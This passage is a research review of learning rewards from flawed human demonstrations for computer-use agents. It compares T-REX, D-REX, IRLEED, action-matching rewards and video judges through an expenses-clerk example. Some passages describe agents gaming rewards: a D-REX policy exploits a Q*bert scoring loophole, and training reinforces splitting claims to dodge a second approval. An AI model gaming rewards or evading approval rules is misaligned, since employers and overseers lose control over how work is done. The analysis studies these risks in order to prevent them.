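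T-REX mostly compares short excerpts, so that a dozen recordings can yield thousands of training pairs. Each excerpt gets the rank of the run it came from, so some labels are wrong. If the clerk deletes and restores a claim during an otherwise excellent run, an excerpt with only those clicks still counts as good work. Such labels should have little effect over many pairs, unless the mistake is more common in the better runs.

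Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, using 12 recordings per game from partly trained AI players and ranking them by their true scores. The new policy beat the best recording in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. It scored 221.3 in Breakout, compared with 32 for the best recording, but scored 0 in Hero, where the best recording scored 13,235. These are the best results from three training attempts. With recordings of human novices, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best human in three of five games.

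The rankings don't have to be perfect. In a simulated robot task, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. When paid online workers ranked the Atari recordings, their majority vote was right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

A reviewer who uses the wrong criterion causes a different problem, because the errors are all in the same direction. Suppose the reviewer ranks the clerk's recordings by how soon the clerk gets paid. Split claims avoid the three-week approval, so the reviewer prefers them to otherwise identical whole claims nine times out of ten. The learned reward is then ln(9/1) = 2.20 higher for splitting. If a reviewer who knows the approval rule compares the same recordings and prefers the whole claims nine times out of ten, the learned reward is 2.20 higher for filing whole.

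The result also depends on how the reviewer measures speed. Splitting a claim means filling in two forms, so a reviewer who counts clicks would rank it lower. But that reviewer would also penalise the clerk for checking the project list to see whether a code is still open.

Some developers already train computer-use agents to prefer shorter runs. In *Beyond Success and Failure*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) give longer successful runs less weight because they consider the extra steps often redundant. They also penalise a failed run less if it followed a successful route for longer. On 222 tasks from OSWorld, their larger model succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 47.3% for a method that ignores these differences. On tasks that all the compared models completed, average length fell from 9.13 to 8.19 steps. The runs came from agents practising the tasks, and a program checked each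 result. In the clerk's office, a preference for short runs would discourage an agent from checking the project code unless the program also tested whether the project was open.

T-REX can work without a reviewer. When Brown and colleagues ranked an AI player's later runs above its earlier ones, the results were mostly comparable to those from true rankings. Someone could likewise rank the clerk's recordings by date. After a year in the job, she probably makes fewer slips, but she may also have learned to split claims, and both changes would count as improvements in the ranking.

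### Rankings made by adding noise

Each correct comparison rules out every reward that would put the two runs in the opposite order. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, calculated how quickly this narrows the possibilities when the reward is a weighted sum of features. To eliminate x% of the possible weightings, it is enough to have

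k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

comparisons that each constrain the weights at random. Seven would eliminate 99%. Real comparisons aren't random in this way, and if the clerk splits the claim in every recording, no ranking of those recordings can show whether splitting is good.

Their method, D-REX, produces its own rankings in four steps:

1. Train a policy to imitate the recordings.
2. Run that policy with increasing amounts of noise, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones.
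3. Rank the runs by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Use T-REX to learn a reward from this ranking.

D-REX assumes that the person does better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the results worse. If so, features that become more common with noise are probably bad, and those that become rarer are probably good. On two simulated robots and seven Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. A simulated running robot scored 972.9, about five times the score of the single recording it learned from. In Q*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

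The assumption works for the clerk's slips but not for her habits. Suppose a policy imitates her perfectly, and at each of two choices a random action is equally likely to be either option.

| Share of random actions | Clicks "Delete claim" instead of "Attach receipt" | Splits a large claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 3% | 95% |
| 50% | 26.5% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Accidental deletions become more common as noise increases, so D-REX would learn to penalise them. An agent that maximised this reward would avoid a mistake that the clerk makes three times in 100. But noise also disrupts her habit of splitting claims, so D-REX would learn to reward splitting. It would probably also reward using the closed project code, since random clicks would rarely select it. Developers would also need a copy of the expenses system in which random clicks couldn't submit real claims.

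*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) criticised D-REX for using the order of the noise levels but ignoring their size. The paper proved that if D-REX compares three runs with different noise levels, it gives the middle run a reward exactly halfway between the other two. If the other two runs have 0% and 100% noise, a run with 1% noise therefore gets the same reward as one with 50%, even though 1% noise may do almost no harm.

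They measured how performance fell with noise in ten games and robot tasks, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted well:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the share of random actions, c sets the height of the curve, k sets its steepness and direction, x₀ is the position of the drop, and y₀ is the baseline. The method, self-supervised reward regression, first runs a version of Fu, Luo and Levine's IRL algorithm to get a rough reward and a policy. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits the curve to those scores. Finally, it trains a new reward whose total for each run matches the height of the curve at that run's noise level.

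On three simulated robots, the new rewards had correlations of 0.941, 0.940 and 0.970 with the true rewards, compared with 0.845, −0.023 and 0.621 for the original D-REX. Policies trained on the new rewards scored about three times as much as the average demonstration. However, for both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards best matched the true one. Nobody could make that choice for the clerk without already knowing what she wants.

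A better curve doesn't solve the problem with habits, because the method still assumes that noise makes the person's behaviour worse. In the follow-up paper *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out two other weaknesses of random noise. The harm it does depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and it doesn't produce the full range of ways to do a task badly. For example, one random click on "Submit" can ruin a claim that would survive ten random clicks on blank space, and random clicks are very unlikely to produce a form filled in carefully but in the wrong currency. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay test more systematic ways of making runs worse, and the learned rewards match the true ones at least as well as before.

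### Comparing several people

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticizes D-REX for treating all demonstrations as equally good, when real collections often include demonstrations from people of different skill levels. If the learner knows who made each recording, it can try to work out what the demonstrators have in common and where each one goes wrong.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) models each person as imperfect in two ways. Person i acts on the reward r + εᵢ, where r is the true reward that everyone shares and εᵢ is a personal bias. The person also chooses actions noisily, following the Boltzmann rule for that biased reward with a personal rationality parameter βᵢ.

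The IRLEED algorithm estimates r and each person's εᵢ and βᵢ together. Like maximum-entropy IRL, it compares the average features in the recordings with those the model predicts. It updates the shared reward by adding up these differences over all the people, giving more weight to people with higher precision. Standard IRL treats all the recordings as coming from one expert, so its policy performs only as well as the average person.

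In the first experiment, five simulated people moved around a small grid. IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL, with the largest gains when people were consistent but biased. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the biases at random around zero, so they tended to cancel out across people. In the hardest version of Lunar Lander, with three biased and inconsistent players, IRLEED scored 1.34 times the best player's score, while the method it builds on scored 0.81 times.

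In Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 910 when trained on recordings of both an expert AI player and skilled human players, 768 with the AI recordings alone and 123 with the human recordings alone. The human recordings came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and timing from the game used for testing. The experiment therefore measures how well IRLEED handles mismatched recordings as much as how well it handles human error.

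Beliaev and Pedarsani can't guarantee that IRLEED recovers the true reward. If all the demonstrators share a bias, the model predicts the same behaviour whether that bias is in the shared reward r or in every personal bias εᵢ. IRLEED penalises large personal biases so that it doesn't use them to explain all behaviour, so whatever the demonstrators have in common tends to end up in r.

That is reasonable for many slips. One clerk misses small buttons on a trackpad, another confuses two icons, and a third swaps digits, so their errors largely average out. But everyone in the office uses the same form, so if its "Attach receipt" button is tiny, they will all tend to miss it.

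Workarounds spread through a department more easily than misclicks do. Suppose five clerks each file 100 large claims. Those with a habit of splitting claims split 95 of them, and the others split five. With every β at 1 and only a slight penalty on personal biases, the shared value of splitting is roughly the average of the five individual estimates.

| Clerks who usually split | Shared value of splitting, relative to filing whole | Whom the learner considers most biased |
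|---:|---:|---|
| 1 of 5 | −1.77 | The one who splits |
| 4 of 5 | +1.77 | The one who files whole |
| 5 of 5 | +2.94 | Nobody |

If the whole department splits claims, a learner that compares colleagues will see the habit as something everyone wants. If one clerk follows the rule, the learner treats her as the exception. Giving more weight to precise people doesn't help, because someone can follow a bad habit consistently. Recordings from a department that files claims whole would show that the two departments work differently, but not why, since approvals there may be faster.

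### Learning from failures

The accounts department sometimes returns a claim, which labels the recording of that claim as a failure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) proposed a way to use such recordings. Its algorithm extends a form of maximum-entropy IRL to look for a policy whose average features match those of the successful recordings and differ from those of the failed ones. In tests with simulated and real robots, it learned faster and generalised better than the standard method, especially when there were few successes.

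Shiarlis and colleagues note that failures can be easier to produce on purpose than successes. An accountant could take a few minutes to record some claims charged to closed projects. If accepted and returned claims both have receipts attached but only the returned ones use closed project codes, the contrast suggests that the codes are why they were returned. The method models the reward as a weighted sum of known features, so those features must include whether the project is open.

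An even older method, by Grollman and Billard, learns from failures alone. According to Brown and colleagues, it needs someone to sort the failures into those that went too far and those that fell short. For example, if the clerk forgets to convert the 80-pound hotel bill and claims 80 euros, while a colleague converts it twice and claims 105.80 euros, the correct amount of 92 euros lies between the two claims. This doesn't work for project codes, because a correct code doesn't lie between two wrong ones.

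Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a network to measure how much an agent's behaviour differs from past failures, and turn that measure into frequent rewards while the agent practises. This performed about as well as existing methods. But an agent can file a claim that differs from every returned claim and is still wrong, so it still needs some measure of success.

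All these methods depend on someone recognising the failure. The clerk's split claims go through, so they would count as successes. A charge to a closed project would also count as a success unless the accounts department noticed it.

### Combining clicks, corrections and words

The clerk can also correct an agent's work or tell it what she wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan's framework, reward-rational choice, treats demonstrations, corrections and instructions as choices that reveal something about the same reward. Each option stands for one or more runs, and the Boltzmann rule compares their average reward with that of the other options. For a demonstration, the options are the runs she could have carried out. For a correction, they are the changes she could have made to the agent's run, including leaving it unchanged. For an instruction, they are the things she could have said, each standing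 for the runs that would comply. If the choices are independent once the reward is known, the learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities.

The multiplication can give badly wrong results when one kind of feedback is much more plentiful. Suppose the learner again compares two rewards. Splitting a claim is worth 1 more than filing it whole under the first reward, and 1 less under the second. At β = 1, 95 split claims and five whole ones favour the first reward by a factor of e⁹⁰. The clerk then tells the agent, "File each trip as one claim." If her only alternative was to tell it to split claims, that instruction favours the second reward by a factor of only e, the same as one whole claim.

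Her instruction would need a β of 90 to carry as much weight as the recordings. The learner could instead treat her habit as a single choice, as in Laidlaw and Dragan's model. Either way, the designer has to decide how much weight to give her instruction relative to the recordings.

Corrections need a similar judgement, because if the clerk submits an agent's draft unchanged, she may have approved it or never looked at it.

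Questions let the learner choose the options and be sure the clerk has seen them. For example, it could ask, "Would you file this claim whole if the second approval took an hour?" Her answer could help distinguish impatience from a wish to avoid the second approver, without the employer having to change anything. But people don't always know what they would do, and someone avoiding scrutiny has a reason not to admit it.

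Each question also interrupts her work, so the learner should ask only when the answer could change what the agent does. If the form now saves drafts reliably and the agent can fill it in directly, the learner doesn't need to ask why she uses a spreadsheet.

### Writing the procedure down

*Work2Skill* turns recordings into written procedures that an agent reads before it starts work. To show why agents need these procedures, the paper gives examples such as the request "submit my reimbursement", which doesn't specify which portal to use, which receipts to attach or what to check first.

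The researchers collected 350 recordings, totalling about eight and a half hours. For each one, an AI agent reads the task and the log of actions, looks at selected images and stretches of video, and drafts a procedure. It can return to the recording to check unclear steps and revise the draft. A second agent then receives its task and the procedure, but never sees the recording.

Four AI models worked on the recorded tasks with and without these procedures, earning partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. The procedures raised average scores by 4.67 to 10.54 points on 64 office and everyday tasks, and by 3.11 to 7.50 points on 286 OSWorld tasks. With them, GPT-5.5 earned full credit on 48.44% of the 64 tasks, up from 23.44%. The procedures also raised scores by 3.93 to 8.64 points on new versions of those tasks with changed details, such as a different flight destination, so they contained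 more than a list of clicks to replay.

The researchers kept only complete recordings in which the person had succeeded. The results therefore show that agents can learn useful procedures from successful work, but not what happens when the work contains a hidden mistake.

The instructions for writing procedures do address some flaws. They tell the AI agent to leave out retries and idle actions unless these teach it how to recover from a problem. They also warn that a recorded change shows how the software works but doesn't authorise further lasting changes the task doesn't require. A strict reading might exclude the clerk's second claim, since her task was to file one.

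When the recording leaves something uncertain, the procedure must either include a check the agent can make on the screen or state the limitation. For the clerk's claim, the check might be "Before submitting, confirm that the project is listed as open." This would prevent her goal error, but the AI agent would write it only if it had identified the project's status as uncertain.

A written procedure should make some workarounds much easier to spot. An accountant might never notice a workaround in 100 screen recordings, and couldn't find it in a neural network's weights. But anyone who knows the rule would recognize "If the total is above 500 euros, file it as two claims" as a workaround, and could delete it. *TimeWarp* has shown that people can refine written plans before an AI agent follows them.

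The sample procedure in *Work2Skill* shows how this could work. It describes how to book a restaurant and choose alternatives, and it keeps the original task's restriction to the Scranton area. Anyone who wants to use it in another city can see the restriction and remove it.

The clerk's workaround may be harder to see. *Work2Skill* writes procedures from one recording at a time, and a single recording of two claims for the same trip doesn't show the 500-euro threshold. The AI agent might write "File the hotel and the train as separate claims", which sounds like ordinary bookkeeping. It would be more likely to find the pattern if it compared many of her recordings, including small claims that she didn't split. The researchers measured how well agents performed with the procedures, but didn't test whether people could find workarounds in them.

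Deleting the sentence about splitting may not be enough either. The clerk has rarely filed a large claim whole, so the procedure may not explain how to request the second approval or what to do while waiting for it. Someone who knows the official route would have to add those steps and say that the agent must not split the claim to avoid them.

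## How do today's computer-use agents get rewards from human recordings?

Developers reward a computer-use agent for repeating the recorded action, train a model to judge its work, or write a program that checks the result. No published work appears to have used IRL in the strict sense to learn a reward from recordings of people working on the web, a phone or a desktop, and then trained an agent on that reward.

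### Inverse reinforcement learning at the screen

Researchers have applied IRL to smaller parts of computer use. *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell, 2012) treats cursor movements as approximate solutions to a control problem and uses the resulting model to predict which target a person is heading for. *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models* (Gaurav and Ziebart, 2019) trains such models to pick the right goal rather than to assign high probability to the whole movement. A model like this might detect that the clerk's cursor was heading for "Attach receipt" when she clicked "Delete claim". But it models only pointer movement, so it doesn't provide a reward for the finished claim.

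*Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) studies how people search menus. It assumes that they search as well as their limits allow, and estimates those limits, such as how long the eye rests on one spot. The result describes the user, so an agent couldn't use it as a reward for a task.

Other work does estimate what users want. *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (2017) proposed applying IRL to logs of people using interactive systems, such as a log of someone searching for "panda" and then clicking on images. *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (2020) used the recovered rewards to improve the system. For the clerk, that would mean fixing the expenses form instead of training an agent to fill it in.

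The closest existing work is *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), which learns a reward for language-model agents from demonstrations alone. In each round, it adjusts the reward to distinguish the expert's actions from those of every earlier version of the agent, then trains the agent on the new reward. The method treats the demonstrations as sequences of successful actions, so if they came from the clerk, it could reward anything she did differently from the agent, including splitting claims. *rePIRL* (2026) applies a similar idea to step-by-step reasoning in text.

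The "inverse dynamics" model that Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built for *VideoAgentTrek* has a name that resembles IRL, but it infers which clicks and keystrokes occurred in a screen video, not what the person wanted. *UI-Mate* can take a demonstration as an extra input while it works, so it can follow an example without turning it into a reward.

### Paying the agent to match the recording

An action-matching reward is a reward paid when the agent's action agrees with the recorded one. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, use this formula:

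r = 0.1 · r_format + 0.9 · r_type · r_text · r_place

Each part of the reward is 1 or 0. The format part is 1 if a program can read the agent's answer. The type part is 1 if the agent chose the same kind of action as the person, such as a click. The text part is 1 if the typed words overlap enough with the recorded ones. The place part is 1 if the click lands inside the box around the recorded target.

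When the clerk clicks "Delete claim" by mistake, that click becomes the recorded target. An agent that clicks "Delete claim" on that screen earns a reward of 1, while one that clicks "Attach receipt" earns 0.1, all of it for the format.

The effect on training depends on what else the agent tries. Yang and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several candidate actions for the same screen, eight in their experiments, and compares their rewards:

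A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes actions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose seven of the eight candidates click "Attach receipt" and one clicks "Delete claim". The wrong click gets an A of 2.65, and each right one gets −0.38. If all eight click "Attach receipt", their rewards are equal and the slip has no effect. Many slips therefore don't affect a competent agent, but when it repeats one, the algorithm strongly reinforces the mistake.

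Under the text rule, only some typing errors in a recording cause a correct agent to fail. If the clerk types "Hotel Brusels two nights", an agent that spells the city correctly still matches three of the four words and passes. But if she types 41.50 instead of 14.50, an agent that enters the right amount matches nothing and fails.

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives one point for the right type of action and up to one more for how close it comes to the reference action. A click on a neighbouring button could earn part of the second point. The reference actions are actions from the agent's own practice that a judge model marked as correct, so human slips don't enter this reward. *SEAgent* also uses what it calls "adversarial imitation", which pushes the agent away from actions that the judge identified as causing a failure but doesn't infer anyone's reward.

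### When the recorded action is only one of several good ones

The clerk can attach a receipt by clicking an icon, using a menu or dragging the file, but the recording contains only the method she used. An agent whose action doesn't match the recording may therefore still be correct, which is why Yang and colleagues call the matching reward "partially verifiable". They assume that the recorded action is always valid, so they treat a match as proof that the agent acted correctly.

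They therefore reduce the penalty for mismatches. For each screen, they multiply the negative values of A by

λ = min(λ₀ + κp, 1)

where p is the share of candidates that match the recording, and λ₀ and κ are settings. With a positive κ, their default, the penalty is smallest when few candidates match. In their 4-billion-parameter model, this raised success on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, from 39.1% to 42.6%. The percentages correspond to 115 tasks, so the gain was four tasks.

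At the clerk's slip, p is 1/8, so the seven clicks on "Attach receipt" receive a smaller penalty. The click on "Delete claim" keeps its full value of 2.65 because the method doesn't change positive values. The method therefore reduces the penalty for good actions that the clerk didn't take, but still rewards the agent for copying her mistakes.

Yang and colleagues also prove a link between matching recorded actions and completing whole tasks:

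success rate ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − V)

H is the maximum number of steps. C measures how far the screens the agent reaches differ from those in the recordings, and equals 1 if each screen occurs equally often in both. M is the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action, and V is the average probability that it takes another valid one. With 20 steps and C = 1, an agent that acts validly 99% of the time succeeds in at least 80% of runs. At 95%, the guaranteed success rate is zero. The proof again assumes that every recorded action is valid. If the recordings contain slips, an agent that copies them gets a higher M without doing the task any better.

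### How GUI-Libra filters the recordings

Yang and colleagues know that recordings contain errors and try to remove them before training. They started with about 170,000 steps from existing web and phone datasets and processed each step as follows:

1. A language model writes the reasoning for the step and names the control to use. It receives the recorded action as a reference but may choose another if it has a good reason. The click coordinates stay as recorded.
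2. Another model predicts the next action ten times. If fewer than three predictions match the recorded action, the step is dropped.
3. A larger model draws a box around the named control. If the recorded click falls outside the box, the step is dropped.

Either check could catch the clerk's slip. A model given the task should rarely predict "Delete claim". If the first model identifies "Attach receipt" as the control to click, the recorded click falls outside that control's box.

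But re-prediction measures how predictable a step is, not whether it is right. If the model predicts the clerk's slip 5% of the time, the slip has about a 1% chance of passing the second check. The check would also have a 68% chance of dropping a useful but unusual step, such as opening the project list to see whether a code is still open, if the model predicts that step 20% of the time. Her split claims might pass more easily, because once the history contains a claim for half the amount, a claim for the other half is predictable.

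The filters kept 81,000 steps. A 3-billion-parameter model trained by imitation on the filtered data was 4.5 percentage points more accurate on multi-step phone tasks than one trained on the unfiltered data. Accuracy here means agreement with recorded actions, after Yang and colleagues had corrected the test labels. They found errors in roughly 20% of the action types and coordinates in AndroidControl, one of the main phone datasets. Some of these errors may come from recording or labelling rather than from the person. The filters also remove ambiguous steps, so the gain doesn't measure the harm from human error.

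Action matching helped overall. The 3-billion-parameter model completed 13.0% of AndroidWorld tasks after imitation training and 25.2% after further training with the matching reward. The 8-billion-parameter version of GUI-Libra completed 42.6%, compared with 30.4% for the model it started from. On a set of web tasks, its score rose from 15.3% to 26.6%.

These results depended partly on a penalty for moving too far from the policy learned by imitation. Without it, the matching reward kept rising during training while success on the phone tasks fell. The correlation between agreement with the recordings and success on real tasks was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it.

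### Using mistakes as negative examples

A recorded mistake can be useful for training if it is labeled as a mistake. *IntentScore* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small reward model on 398,828 steps from AgentNet, which labels each step as correct or incorrect. The labels presumably come from the reflector that Wang and colleagues used to filter the same data. The reward model scores a proposed action based on the screen, the recent history and the agent's stated reason for the action.

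Part of the training minimises

max(0, m − f(s, a⁺) + f(s, a⁻))

Here f is the score, a⁺ is a correct action on screen s, and a⁻ is an incorrect one. The expression reaches zero once the correct action scores higher than the incorrect one by at least the margin m. The clerk's click on "Delete claim" can be used as a⁻, so that training lowers the score of similar clicks. When the researchers trained the model only to recognise which actions went with which screens, it gave correct and incorrect actions almost the same score.

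They also use the recorded steps just before and after the correct one as examples of incorrect actions, which makes sense when the order matters. But if the clerk always enters the date before the amount, the model may learn to give a lower score to an agent that enters the amount first, even though the form accepts either order.

Chen and colleagues tested IntentScore by having an existing agent propose several actions at each step and using the model to choose among them. The agent's success rate on OSWorld rose by 6.9 points to 52.1%. On held-out recordings, IntentScore scored the correct action above a labelled mistake 99.7% of the time. That figure measures agreement with AgentNet's labels, which cover only errors that show immediately.

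### Judging a video of the whole run

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained a reward model, ExeVRM, to judge whether a complete run fulfilled the instruction. The model receives the instruction and a video with one screenshot per step, but not the agent's reasoning or a list of its actions.

The training data combine AgentNet's human recordings, a second set of demonstrations called ScaleCUA, and about 23,000 runs by 30 AI agents on OSWorld. Scripts labelled each OSWorld run as a success or a failure, and 32% succeeded. The demonstrations were treated as successes because they had been collected as examples of successful work.

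To create failures, Song and colleagues gave a language model part of a demonstration and asked it to write an instruction that was plausible on those screens but didn't match what happened. For the clerk's recording, it might write "file the claim for the Paris trip". The model also marked the step where the mismatch became clear, and people checked the results.

Treating human recordings as successes is risky. Chen and colleagues give less weight to AgentNet tasks with a failed or unknown outcome, so the dataset evidently contains some. Song and colleagues appear to have trained ExeVRM on the whole dataset. Unless they corrected the labels of the failed tasks, ExeVRM learned from some failures labelled as successes. With such labels, the clerk's charge to project 417 would count as a correct way to file the Brussels claim.

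The larger version of ExeVRM correctly judged 84.7% of 789 test runs, about half of which were successful. It accepted 87.7% of the successful runs (its recall), and 82.9% of the runs it accepted were successful (its precision). The best general-purpose model tested, Seed-2.0 Pro, had 80.3% accuracy and 74.7% recall.

ExeVRM's advantage was largest on human recordings from Mac and Windows, where it scored 89.0% against 81.0% for Seed-2.0 Pro. The failures there came from mismatched instructions, like those in its training data. On the agents' Ubuntu runs, where the failures were real, ExeVRM scored 82.5%, behind Seed-2.0 Pro at 85.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.6%. Those runs covered only ten tasks, but they are closer to what a judge would score during training.

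Real runs may also include more failures than the test did. ExeVRM's results imply that it accepted about 18% of the failed runs in the test. If only 32% of an agent's runs succeeded, and ExeVRM accepted successful and failed runs at the same rates as in the test, about 30% of the runs it accepted would be failures.

The video would at least show the clerk taking a forbidden route by filing two claims for one trip. But ExeVRM has no access to her employer's rules unless the instruction includes them, and its training labels don't mark a run as wrong because of the route it took. It might reject the split claims as a mismatch if the instruction were "file the Brussels trip as one claim", but "file the claim for the Brussels trip" would give it no basis for rejecting them.

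### Correcting for a judge's error rate

If a judge makes mistakes at a known rate, a formula can adjust the rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained an agent with a judge model that receives only the instruction and the final screenshot. The raw reward r̃ is 1 if the judge accepts the run and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward is

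r̂ = (r̃ − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

where e₊ is the share of successful runs that the judge rejects and e₋ is the share of failed runs that it accepts. The researchers estimated both from separate runs with known outcomes.

The reported figures for Linux imply that the judge rejected 52% of successful runs and accepted 25% of failed ones. An accepted run then gets a reward of 3.30, and a rejected run gets −1.12. A single reward can be far from the correct value, but the rewards average 1 for successful runs and 0 for failed ones.

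The corrected rewards gave higher success rates on all three benchmarks when Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate model for each operating system.

| Benchmark | Before training | Raw reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

It is unclear why the correction helps this much. If the error rates are the same for every task, the formula subtracts one constant from every reward and divides the result by another. As long as the judge is better than chance, the correction can't change which of two policies has the higher average reward, except through discounting. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such changes don't affect this type of training in expectation, though they can affect its stability. The gains may therefore come from the size of the training updates, from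 discounting or from chance.

The correction can make systematic errors worse. Suppose the judge accepts every claim charged to a closed project because the final screenshot shows "Submitted". The true reward is 0, but the correction, using the Linux error rates, raises the reward for each of these claims to 3.30.

Sumyk and Kosovan note that error rates can vary with the type of task and change as the agent improves, and they suggest estimating separate rates for different types. That could help if the judge is only less reliable on some of them. But if it accepts every correct claim and every claim charged to a closed project, then e₋ = 1 and e₊ = 0 for this distinction, and the formula divides by zero. The judge's verdicts then contain no information about whether the project is open, so no formula can recover it.

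### Checking the final state

OSWorld uses a script for each task instead of a judge. The script inspects the computer after the agent finishes. For the clerk's claim, it could check the expenses system for a submitted claim with the right amount and a receipt. It would ignore the deleted claim, because the clerk restored it, and it would accept a receipt attached by any method.

| What the clerk does | Action-matching reward | Judge of the whole run | Final-state check |
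|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the claim by mistake and restores it | Pays for both actions unless a filter removes the mistake | Should accept the run | Accepts the result |
| Charges the trip to a closed project | Pays for choosing the closed code | Probably accepts the run unless it knows the project has closed | Rejects the result only if the script checks the project's status |
| Splits a 700-euro claim in two | Pays for each step of the split | Probably accepts the run unless the instruction asks for one claim | Accepts the result if the script adds up the total, but not if it requires a single claim |

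With such checks, an agent can learn from its own attempts without needing a reward derived from human recordings. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, describes training an agent this way in roughly 10,000 simulated environments at once, with some runs longer than 100 steps. The agent completed 79.5% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, but only 13.9% on the harder OSWorld-v2. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent practicing with reliable rewards can improve on noisy demonstrations and find more efficient routes than people used.

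More efficient routes aren't always permitted. Suppose the script for a 700-euro claim checks that the clerk receives the full amount within two weeks. The second approval takes three weeks, so an agent that files a single claim will fail, while one that splits it into smaller claims will succeed. Training will then reinforce the workaround even if no recording contains it. To prevent this, whoever writes the script has to know the approval rule and make the script check for other claims for the same trip.

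## Do agents trained on flawed recordings copy the flaws?

The cleanest test would be to train two copies of an agent on the same human recordings, one with the mistakes left in and one with them removed, and then compare what the copies do. The main experiments on computer use either change something besides the mistakes or use recordings of AI agents, whose mistakes differ from people's.

### A human dataset that made an agent worse

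In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) started with UI-TARS 7B, an agent that completed 26.3% of the tasks in OSWorld. They trained it further on AgentNet, the human recordings that Wang and colleagues collected. After one pass through the data, it completed only 8–10%.

They then trained the same agent on their own dataset, ProCUA, and its success rate rose to 45.0%. ProCUA contains 93,000 runs in which an AI model, Kimi-K2.5, invented the tasks and carried them out. It includes no human clicks, though AgentNet's written instructions served as style examples for the new tasks.

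Jung and colleagues blame AgentNet's result on too little variety in the tasks, a lack of complex work across several applications, and "annotation noise", meaning errors in the recordings. They tested only variety separately. They drew four training sets from the pool of agent-made runs and trained on each for about 700 updates. The set balanced by combination of applications gave a success rate of 30.9%, compared with 27.3% for the unbalanced set. The sets balanced in two other ways did slightly worse than the unbalanced one. None of the four sets contained AgentNet recordings, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm human errors did.

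The datasets also differ in ways unrelated to errors. ProCUA's runs average about 30 steps and AgentNet's 18.6. Clicks make up about 63% of AgentNet's actions and 41% of ProCUA's, which include more keyboard actions. Some of ProCUA's desktops started from OSWorld's set-up files, so the test would have been more familiar to an agent trained on them. The description of the experiment doesn't mention whether training left out the AgentNet steps that Wang and colleagues' reflector had marked as wrong.

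ProCUA also contains mistakes. Kimi-K2.5 marked its own tasks as finished or unfinished, with no outside check. About 64% of the runs returned to an earlier screen at least once, sometimes to recover from an error.

The agent also scored only 11.7% early in its training on ProCUA. Part of AgentNet's damage may therefore come from retraining a finished agent on data in an unfamiliar form. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent had recovered to 27.3% after about 700 updates on ProCUA but scored only 8–10% after 750 on AgentNet.

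Wang and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model, which learned from AgentNet but started from a different base model, scores 25.0% on OSWorld, so the errors in the recordings alone don't limit an agent to 10%. A success rate also doesn't show why an agent failed. An agent that misclicks like the annotators, one that stops too early and one that writes its commands in the wrong format can all score 10%. To find out whether the retrained agent copied people's mistakes, someone would have to compare its failures with the errors in the recordings.

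### Training with and without bad steps

*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that is missing for AgentNet, but with runs by an AI agent. OpenAI's computer-use agent attempted 1,326 web tasks 16 times each, and GPT-4o judged 13,338 of these runs successful. Another model, o4-mini, then scored every step from 0 to 10, based on whether the action helped and whether any of three alternatives would have been better. Fewer than half of the steps in the successful runs passed.

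The researchers trained one model on all 97,000 steps and another on only the 46,000 that passed. Both models could still see the bad steps in the history, as in Wang and colleagues' method. Average success across ten websites was 29.9% with all the steps and 39.6% with only the good ones, although the second model had half as many actions to learn from.

A further test kept the data fixed at 100,000 steps and varied the pass mark. The model completed 29.7% of the tasks on a web benchmark with a pass mark of 2 and 43.3% with a pass mark of 5. Raising the mark to 8 brought no further gain. In a separately collected set of runs, filtering raised success on the same benchmark from 27.0% to 38.4%.

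This is good evidence that imitating bad steps makes an agent worse. It is weaker evidence about outright mistakes, because the grader, o4-mini, also marked down steps that were only slow, such as scrolling when the answer was already on the screen. In a sample of 100 steps, its grades matched a human check on 73. Most of the disagreements were about exploratory steps, which o4-mini judged more harshly. Of the 47 steps that o4-mini passed, 11 failed the human check. The filtered data evidently still contained many doubtful steps, but training on that data helped.

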